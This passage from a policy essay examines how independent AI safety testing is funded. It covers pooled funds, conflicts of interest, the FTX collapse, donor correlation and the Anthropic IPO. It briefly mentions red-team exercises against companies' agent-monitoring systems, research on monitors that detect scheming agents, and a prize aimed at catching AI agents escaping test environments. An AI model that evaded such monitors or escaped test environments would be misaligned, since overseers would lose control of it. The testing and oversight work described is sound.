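The experiment simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, where their pay came from and how their work was checked, so it can't show what a pool would achieve alone. If the plants had paid into a pool but still chosen their auditors, an auditor who wanted work the next year would have had much the same reason to please them.

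AI testing also differs from measuring soot, which has standard instruments and a legal limit, because testers still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities in an AI system. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and few groups can test them, which leaves little room for random assignment. A well-known research group also has more reputation to lose than a local auditor. But the temptation is similar wherever a company has promised extra safeguards once a model passes some threshold, since a result just below it lets the company avoid adding them.

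These details may soon be very important. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies agreed with the White House on a framework for outside auditors to assess their models' safety risks, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund*. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the old system in Gujarat.

An arrangement closer to the new system would have the companies pay into a fund that chooses the testers and has a second team repeat some of their work. If the second team repeated one test in five, chosen at random, a tester who had softened five results would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. The repeats would add about a fifth to the cost of testing.

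### Four ways to pay for a test

Money for AI evaluation comes by four main routes, which differ in who can take it away.

| Who pays | Example | Who can stop the money | What a pool changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested company | Epoch AI's contracts with AI companies | That company | Nothing, as there is no pool |
| Several companies, through a fund | The AI Safety Fund | The fund's managers, or companies that stop contributing | One company can't easily punish one tester |
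| Foundations and individual donors | Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research | Each donor | One donor's exit hurts less, but one panel can reject a tester everywhere |
| A government | The UK AI Security Institute's support for METR | Ministers or officials | Several governments could share the cost and the political pressure |

Many testers combine these routes. Epoch AI's *Support us* states that most of the group's money comes from grants and donations, but that some comes from large AI companies such as Google and from the British government. Epoch AI worked with OpenAI to create a leading mathematics benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models. Joint projects bring in money and expertise, but a company that helps to pay for a benchmark may want to see the questions, and seeing them would make its own scores harder to trust.

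A pool can do a lot to protect testers when companies pay for the testing. Suppose four companies each spend $1 million a year on outside testing, and there are four testers. If each company hires one tester, a company that dislikes a report can end the contract and leave that tester with nothing. If the companies instead pay into a pool that gives each tester $1 million, the company can retaliate only by leaving the pool. Each tester then loses $250,000, including the three that did nothing to upset the company. This protection disappears if the company can persuade the pool's managers to drop the tester.

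Pooling the money does not give testers access to models, though. A company can refuse to let testers study an unreleased model whether a rival, a foundation or a ministry pays them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement about the testing group METR, described its work with companies as informal pilots and said that METR did not yet have formal access commitments. A law that gave a government or its chosen testers the right to inspect models would deal with this problem.

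Giving testers free access to a model is also a way of funding them, because companies normally charge by the token, a small piece of text, and a serious evaluation can use a great many tokens. A foundation could pay the normal price for tokens on a public model. An unreleased model has no price, so testers have to rely on the company's goodwill for access.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest attempt to pool company money for testing. Its backers were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million and was meant to support standardised third-party tests of advanced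 models. The Forum doesn't break down the money by backer, so outsiders can't tell how much came from the companies.

At first the Meridian Institute administered the fund independently of the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* announced the first round in April 2024. That round had no open competition, and the money went to invited researchers working on evaluations, benchmarks and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

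The fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of models. This made grantees less dependent on the companies' permission, because anyone can sign up to use a public model. But the fund couldn't pay for tests that might stop a release, or for tests of models that companies use only internally. METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment (METR, *Updates*). If so, the fund's rule excluded some of the most important tests.

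For its second round, the fund issued open calls for proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 winners from over 100 proposals. They shared more than $5 million. The average grant was at least $455,000, a little less than the Alignment Project's average. No more than 11% of proposals were funded, a slightly higher rate than the Alignment Project's.

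Seven of the 11 projects appear from their titles to test AI systems or the people who use them. SecureBio, for instance, evaluates whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois tests the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. Morgan State University compares how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The other four projects include Apollo Research's work on monitors that check AI agents for signs of scheming.

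About a year passed between the calls and the announcement. Some grantees may have started earlier, but a year is a long time in a field where a new model can make last year's test results obsolete.

In June 2025, between the calls and the announcement, Meridian said it was closing down. The Forum could have looked for another independent administrator but began managing the fund itself, so a body founded by four of the companies being tested now manages the money for testing them. There is no sign that the companies pushed Meridian out, and they may simply have wanted to avoid delaying the grants.

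There is also no public evidence that the change softened the tests. Several of the funded projects could easily produce results the companies wouldn't like, and the topics date from Meridian's time. The Forum called the selection rigorous but didn't name the reviewers, so it is hard for outsiders to judge. An applicant who has harshly criticised a founding company can't know whether that counted against the proposal.

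Losing an AI Safety Fund grant would not seriously threaten the larger testing groups. FAR.AI received one of the fund's 11 grants, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* covers commitments for the same year. An average grant from the fund would be about 1.5% of that $30 million. The loss would hurt a small company or a university team much more.

The fund now seems to be winding down. Manifund found no new grantees or news from it in 2026. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrow research projects that address urgent bottlenecks. It hasn't announced a new round of contributions. Each company has an incentive to wait for the others to pay first.

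The mix of backers caused another problem, which a pool of only philanthropists would avoid. Some testers refuse money from AI companies, so they would presumably have to turn down this fund's grants too. Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation can support such testers only with money they keep outside the pool, as they do for METR.

### How METR and Redwood Research are funded

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Both depend mainly on philanthropy, but METR names many more funding sources.

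METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the $10 million the AI Safety Fund started with. METR's website lists funding from foundations, individuals, the UK AI Security Institute, pooled funds run by Longview and the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR also has a small contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

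METR's first large grant came in 2024 from the Audacious Project, the initiative behind the donor meeting described earlier. The money also supported the policy research institute RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR tested whether AI systems could act as autonomous agents, while RAND focused mainly on whether people could misuse them. This gave the donors broader coverage, but not a second assessment of either subject.

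METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and says it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. But it uses a significant number of free tokens from the companies, for general research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company stopped providing free tokens, METR could keep paying its staff but would have to buy tokens or do less work.

METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier post in her *quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She described these donations and METR's free access to models as conflicting incentives. According to its *Why donate?* page, METR now can't accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction.

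Redwood depends much more on one funder. By July 2022 it had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to an EA Forum page on the group. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 88% of the money from those two sources. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, has since approved the two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood.

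In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) puts Redwood's grant at $36 million. This is about half of $70 million, so it may be the amount for one year, though the two figures could also refer to different grants.

METR does not name Coefficient among its supporters, although it says it has many others. There is no evidence that Coefficient wanted a lenient report on OpenAI, but if it had, it would have had far more influence over Redwood than over METR. The separate funding means that readers don't have to rely only on Coefficient's good intentions.

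The two groups are not completely independent, however. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Testers and funders also have personal links. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which Schmidt Sciences supports, and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI. Such boards need people who understand the field, but a rival tester applying to the programme might reasonably want to know whether she takes part in decisions about METR's competitors.

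### Keeping a distance from AI companies

A tester can take no money from AI companies and still depend on people who own shares in them. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and his stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. He and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle early in 2025. Tuna said this would return any large profit to philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, but neither they nor the foundation owns shares in OpenAI.

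Because of the transfer, the couple will no longer profit personally from the Anthropic stake. But their philanthropy will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well, which matters to anyone hoping for a grant. Stan sees a wider problem in which independent scrutiny of AI companies comes to depend on what those companies are worth.

There are close personal ties too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. The article also discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so journalists who examine the field's conflicts of interest can have one themselves.

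Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers some of these ties among its staff. Grant investigators must list relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then require an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list, and Coefficient discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

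Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026, it added a rule that it will donate any shares it receives from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

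This is stricter than moving shares into a vehicle that pays for more of one's own philanthropy. But Coefficient already supports the malaria charity, so if the shares are valuable, Coefficient might give the charity less cash and spend the difference elsewhere. The effect is probably small, because the charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new money over six years. The rule also doesn't apply retroactively, so Moskovitz's older stake in Anthropic stays in its separate vehicle.

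Astralis, the pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. These restrictions suit its work well, because it supports METR and is considering how to fund oversight of AI companies. Astralis also says that no single donor dominates the fund.

A tester that won't accept employees' money turns down a growing source of donations, possibly the largest new one in the field, while less strict competitors can use that money to hire staff. Anthropic's seven founders have all promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer estimated at $37.8 billion in total at the company's value in February 2026. In early October 2026 the company was on track to begin trading on the stock market by late November, according to The Business Times.

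Pooling makes such rules harder to apply. Suppose an Anthropic employee gives $1 million to a fund with many donors, and the fund's managers decide to support a tester. The employee didn't direct the grant and may not even know about it. The pool could be a useful barrier between the donor and the tester, or a way round the ban. Whether the ban applies should depend on whether the employee can influence the managers. A donor who supplies 2% of a fund probably can't, but one who supplies 60% can probably do so without asking for anything.

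Public funds raise the same difficulty, since companies also contribute to the Alignment Project. Pooled funds that pay for testing could help by publishing the percentage of their money that comes from each donor and any stock that large donors own in AI companies. Testers could then apply their own rules, and readers of their reports could decide how much to worry.

### When a second test is worth paying for

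If several groups test the same models, donors will be tempted to save money by merging the groups. How much they would save, and what they would lose, depends on which parts they merge. Suppose a set of tests costs $3 million to build, running it on one model costs $200,000, and five important models come out each year.

| Arrangement | Building the tests | Running them | Total | Separate results per model |
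|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three testers, each with its own tests | $9 million | $3 million | $12 million | 3 |
| Three testers that share one set | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million | 3 |
| One tester | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million | 1 |

In a hypothetical case with three testing teams, sharing the tests saves $6 million and keeps the teams separate. Merging the teams as well saves only another $2 million and leaves no other team to notice if the remaining one gives a model too little time or interprets the results too generously. The same pattern appears whenever tests are expensive to build and fairly cheap to repeat.

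If the three teams share tests, they will all repeat any flaw in them. A sensible compromise is to share the expensive parts that involve little judgment, such as secure computers, the software that runs the tests, and data on how long people take to do the same tasks. Each team could still write some of its own tests and draw its own conclusions.

Security is a good candidate for sharing. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Small testers may struggle to defend themselves against such attacks, and companies will hesitate to give access to a group that might leak their secrets. A shared secure facility would spread the cost of good protection, but a successful attack on it could expose every tester's work at once.

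Separate teams can also estimate how much they have both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish: they catch some, mark them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one team finds *a* security flaws in a system, another finds *b* and *c* of the flaws are the same, the estimated total is:

N = (a × b) / c

Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, 6 of which the first team also found. The estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four probably remain. If the donors had merged the teams, the joint team might have found the same 16 flaws, but nobody would have known roughly how many were left.

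The overlap between two teams' findings can be used to estimate how many flaws a system has, but only if the teams search independently. Two teams with the same training will tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Donors should therefore prefer a second team with different methods and ask both teams to record their results before comparing them.

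METR's recent work gives some idea of what an extra team can find. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The later exercise at OpenAI also found several. Both companies already had strong reasons to look for these flaws themselves. The exercises don't show how much a second outside team would have added, because METR worked alone at Anthropic and jointly with Redwood at OpenAI.

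A second test can also protect the company. If one team wrongly reports that a model can help build a weapon, another team may trace the result to a faulty test before the company delays a useful product. Companies might therefore accept some duplicate testing, provided they can't publish only the more favorable report.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect each other, under independent supervision, for risks such as leaks and AI agents escaping from test environments. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million. He will add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million, so other funders would have to give $10 million for the prize to reach its maximum.

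A rival company's engineers know where to look for faults in an AI system and have a commercial reason to look hard, whereas an auditor hired by the system's developer has a commercial reason to go easy. But rivals might also want to learn trade secrets, or agree to overlook each other's faults. The prize has no deadline, and companies can ask the fund to confirm that they are eligible before they begin.

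## What happens when a large source of money fails

If Tallinn stopped giving, SFF's main round, its Speculation Grants and the new inspection prize would all shrink together.

Researchers can depend on one source of money, on one selection process, or on both. If a selection panel rejects a line of research, the money goes to other projects and the field's total funding stays the same. A donor's bankruptcy reduces that total, and even projects that every reviewer admired lose their money.

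| | One main source | Many sources |
|---|---|---|
| One selection process | GTR AI Safety Fund | Transformative AI Fund, Astralis |
| Many selection processes | SFF's Speculation Grants | METR's mix of foundations, individuals and governments |

Pooling makes grantees depend on a fund's selection process, but it usually makes them less dependent on any single donor, because a fund with twenty donors can lose one and carry on. That protection is weak if one donor supplies 80% of the pool. The selection process can also fail while the fund's finances are sound, as when the Long-Term Future Fund closed with money left to give away.

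### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The best-known case is the failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. The FTX Foundation had created the Future Fund to make grants and investments in ambitious projects, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supplied the money. Bankman-Fried was then the most prominent donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that do the most good.

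When the fund launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across several causes, including AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund has given less than a quarter of that amount since 2017.

The Future Fund found projects through an open call, its staff's own search, and more than 100 regrantors who could recommend grants. An applicant turned down by one regrantor could approach another. Having several routes to a grant did not protect the fund when FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them.

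*The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (Beckstead, 2022) announced on 10 November that the whole team was leaving and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Anyone who had hired staff or left a job because of a promised grant needed another funder.

Some of the money had already gone to other grantmakers. Fortune (2022) reported that $15 million went to Longview, which listed two people from the Future Fund as advisers: Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, and the philosopher William MacAskill. A researcher with one grant from Longview and one from the Future Fund would have seemed to have two funders, but could have been relying on FTX for both.

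Grantees could also lose money they had already received. American bankruptcy law lets an insolvent company's estate try to recover some earlier payments to repay its creditors, which is called a clawback. Commenters on Beckstead's post worried about this from the start. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, decided to return its $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the charity group that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to pay back about $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX sources in 2022.

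Other funders replaced some of the lost money. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX funding, and SFF directed people with urgent needs to its Speculation Grants. But Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to this kind of work until January while it reconsidered how selective to be. As a result, even groups that had never taken FTX money waited longer and competed with more applicants.

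Open Philanthropy had less money to spare than a year earlier. Shares in Facebook's parent company, the origin of Moskovitz's fortune, had lost about three-quarters of their value since September 2021. Rising interest rates had hurt both technology shares and cryptocurrencies, so the field's two largest sources of money weakened in the same year for partly the same reason.

A pooled fund could have spread the loss across all its grantees. If FTX had supplied 30% of the money and other donors 70%, every grantee could have taken a 30% cut, which most teams can survive, instead of three in ten losing everything. But the bankruptcy estate might have pursued the fund, and grantees who had never dealt with FTX would then have had to wait for the legal claims to be resolved.

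### How much protection extra donors give

How much a field gains from having more donors depends on whether their fortunes move together. Suppose N donors give equal amounts on average. Each donor's giving has a standard deviation of s, measured as a percentage of its average, and the correlation between any two donors is r. The standard deviation of the total, again as a percentage of its average, is:

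s × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) r)

The 1/N part comes from fluctuations specific to each donor, which increasingly cancel out as more donors join. The part with r comes from what the donors have in common, and adding donors doesn't remove it. The table shows the standard deviation of the total when s is 50%.

| Number of equal donors | Independent (r = 0) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
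| 3 | 29% | 37% | 47% |
| 10 | 16% | 30% | 45% |
| 100 | 5% | 28% | 45% |

With a correlation of 0.8, ten donors are barely safer than one, and adding ninety more makes almost no difference. Adding one donor independent of the ten would help much more. If that donor were as variable as each of the others and supplied a fifth of the money, the figure would fall from 45% to 38%.

The formula also works for donors of unequal size if the concentration index H replaces 1/N. Manifund's figures for 2026 give an H of 0.330, so the results are about the same as in the row for three donors.

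These numbers could be misleading for two reasons. First, donors' giving often varies less than their wealth, as when Good Ventures commits money to GiveWell years ahead, so the true s may be well below 50%. Second, donors' giving can become more correlated in a crisis. Two donors with different investments may look unrelated for years and then both stop giving in the same crash.

### Money that depends on AI companies

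The formula matters now because much of the expected new money depends on the value of two companies. Anthropic applied on 26 October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq, according to Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026), and trading began on 19 November. At the offer price, the 80% of their shares that its founders have promised to give away was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about three times Transformer's February estimate.

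Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Estimates of the total committed by the company and its staff vary. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* relays a figure of about $156 billion. But at KSL's $1.5 trillion valuation, the fund's 5% would be worth $75 billion, and adding the founders' $112 billion already brings the total to $187 billion. Dagens PS stresses that these are possible future values and that the founders can withdraw their promises.

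The share price has already swung widely. The table uses prices from The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) and Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and assumes the founders kept all the shares they had promised to give away.

| Moment | Share price | Value of the founders' promise |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
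| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $150 billion |
| Low point, 25 November | $73.85 | $100 billion |
| Record high, 3 December | $122.18 | $165 billion |

The promise gained $65 billion in the eight days between its low point and its record. That is about 35 times what all the funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give in 2026. Nobody's plans for AI safety changed nearly that much in a week, and most of the money can't be donated yet because, according to KSL, many employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring. If the price then returned to its November low, a gift planned at the December record would be 40% smaller.

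OpenAI's money is further away. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company would probably be ready to do so in 2027. Meanwhile it had lowered the valuation it sought from private investors from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to *ChatGPT'nin sahibi OpenAI halka arz için tarih verdi!*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Stan points out that Berger's projection of $40 billion a year in new giving assumes that both companies go public. At least part of that giving will therefore have to wait.

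A slump in AI would probably hit several large donors at once, because existing funders have ties to the same companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive behind Schmidt Sciences, all invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round, according to the company's announcement. The OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences account for 72% of the money in Manifund's table for 2026. That figure overstates the risk, since Moskovitz and Schmidt made their fortunes elsewhere and the investors may have sold some of their shares.

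But AI shares do not always move together. On 23 November Nvidia's shares jumped 31% after the company reinstated its chief executive, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic's shares did not rise with Nvidia's, and they fell below their offer price the next day. A few days of trading can't establish a long-run correlation, so the 0.8 in the table above is only an illustration.

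Some donors might welcome a link between their wealth and the value of AI companies. If these companies become much more valuable because their systems are more powerful, the risks probably grow too, and donors who own shares in them will have more to spend when the field needs it. Investors call this mission hedging. If AI progress stalls, donors will have less money, but there will be less danger to address.

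The hedge fails when shares fall for reasons that don't make AI systems safer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, for example, linked November's drop to a wider sell-off in technology shares and to worries about valuations and the cost of data centres. A serious accident would be worse, since it could wipe out much of the companies' value just as independent research became more urgent. Dagens PS reports that the Public Benefit Fund will receive extra shares if the company's valuation passes certain levels, which may tie funding more closely to that valuation.

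Donors can reduce the problem by selling some shares early and holding the proceeds in something unrelated to AI. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, each sold more than $280 million of shares the day after the listing, but it did not report what the money was for. Donors who sell early can miss later gains. Someone who sold at the November low to protect a grant budget, for example, would have missed a 65% rise by 3 December.

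Not all of this money will go to AI safety. The Associated Press report published by KSL says that charities helping the global poor and animals are also preparing for it. Berger said he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the new giving. If he is right, the field will gain more selection processes, but most of the new donors will still own the same shares.

### Political attacks on funders

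A funder can also lose its usefulness without losing any money. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that senior figures in the Trump administration made effective altruism a target in September 2026. The attacks followed several public warnings about AI, including Amodei's call to slow its development. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described an effort to make him the face of AI "doomerism".

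Official Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) also described a White House memo that called the movement globalist and sectarian. The memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, described organisations with ties to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation.

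Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics saw the campaign against effective altruism as a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, replied in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that the attackers did not understand its aims of saving lives, reducing suffering and preventing catastrophes.

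So far these attacks have mostly consisted of words and images. They could still harm grantees if a university, a government agency or a member of Congress became reluctant to work with a group because of who funds it. Some of this risk is familiar from 2022, when the FTX scandal badly damaged the whole movement's reputation, including that of people who had nothing to do with the exchange.

Having separate funders protects a grantee less if one controversy can affect them all. Suppose three funders each supply a third of a group's budget, and in a given year each has a 10% chance of becoming too controversial for the group to keep. If the risks are independent, the group has a 0.1% chance of losing all its money. If there is an even chance that any controversy affects all three together, that rises to about 5%.

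The autumn's attacks look more like the second case, because they targeted a movement rather than a particular fund. Yáñez-Richards lists Moskovitz and Tallinn together as the movement's patrons, although Coefficient and SFF have different staff and choose grants differently. Coefficient's new name hasn't helped much either, since the same article gives the old name first and adds the new one in brackets.

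Separation helps more when the danger is legal or administrative. A lawsuit, a tax investigation or a ban on foreign grants applies to a particular organisation, so a group with other funders can keep working. A tester also benefits from being able to show that some of its supporters have no connection with the movement. METR, for example, can point to support from the British government and from foundations such as Packard. A politician who dismisses one funder as a "doomer" would need a different argument for each of the others.

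Distributing one donor's money through several separately named funds could backfire. Sacks alleges that many organisations are part of one complex, and if a journalist traced five apparently independent funds to one fortune, that would seem to confirm his claim. Grantees are safer if their funders publish where the money comes from, even though critics can quote those disclosures.

Large donors can also spread political trouble from one cause to another. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the effective altruism movement has for years given much more to global health than to AI. A malaria charity has no stake in arguments about AI regulation, but it could suffer from them if it shares a donor with an AI safety group.

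Government money has political risks of its own. A group that replaced Coefficient's support with a grant from AI Forge would depend on the administration that made the attacks. British or European money would be less exposed to American politics, though foreign funding can attract suspicion too. For a group that relies on Anthropic shareholders, hostility to AI companies could also become a bigger problem than hostility to effective altruism. According to The Korea Times, AI arguably contributed to a sweeping victory for Democrats sceptical of data centres in November's US midterm elections.

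### Reserves, longer grants and more funders

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* similarly says that diverse funding should help FAR.AI get through changes in the funding environment and offer researchers long-term positions. FAR.AI named five principal supporters for 2025: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

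These five funders share some of their sources of money. The Georgetown centre started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Tallinn is SFF's main donor and also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, as did Schmidt Sciences. Much of the support therefore comes from three fortunes and four AI companies. FAR.AI is still much better off than it would be with one funder, because each of the five decides for itself, so a change of strategy at Coefficient would affect only part of the budget. However, a crash in AI shares could affect nearly all of it.

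Each extra funder takes time to manage. If each one required 80 hours a year of applications, calls and reports, five funders would take 400 hours, which is less than 1% of the working time of a 30-person team but almost a quarter of an independent researcher's year. Having several funders is therefore practical for large organisations but mostly not for individuals. A pooled fund with many donors gives an individual some of the protection of having several funders and requires only one application, but the individual then relies on one panel.

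When a funder leaves, a group's cash reserve lasts longer if it has other funders. A reserve that covers six months of spending lasts six months if the group loses its only funder. If the lost funder supplied a third of the budget, the same reserve lasts 18 months, long enough for several application rounds.

Reserves are slow to build. A group that saves 10% of a steady income needs four and a half years to put aside six months of spending. Growth makes this harder, because when a team doubles in size, a six-month reserve covers only three months. FAR.AI, for example, planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Money held in reserve also isn't funding research, which people who expect very powerful AI within a few years will find especially hard to accept.

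Funders may also penalize groups for saving. In the S-process, an additional dollar counts for less if the group already has plenty of cash, so two equally good teams could receive different grants because one of them had saved. Funders who want resilient grantees have to tell reviewers to ignore a reasonable reserve, or pay for it openly.

Multi-year grants move some of the risk from the grantee to the funder. A fund that gives $30 million a year, all in three-year grants, has only about $10 million of each year's budget free for new decisions once the programme is running steadily. Newcomers have less to compete for, and the fund may keep paying for a line of research after it becomes outdated. A promise protects a grantee only while the donor can keep it, as FTX's grantees found out. Payment in advance is safer for the grantee but gives the funder less power to stop a project that goes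 badly. Coefficient's grant to Resolution, which is partly guaranteed and partly conditional, is a compromise.

Donors could also keep one reserve for many grantees. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance per year of losing their main funder, and each would need $1 million to survive until it found another. Separate reserves would require $10 million. If the risks are independent, a shared reserve of $3 million would cover every loss in about 99% of years. But if all ten groups depend on the same donor, the shared reserve could rescue only three if that donor failed. Such a reserve therefore needs money from donors whose wealth does not depend on AI companies, and it should not hold AI shares.
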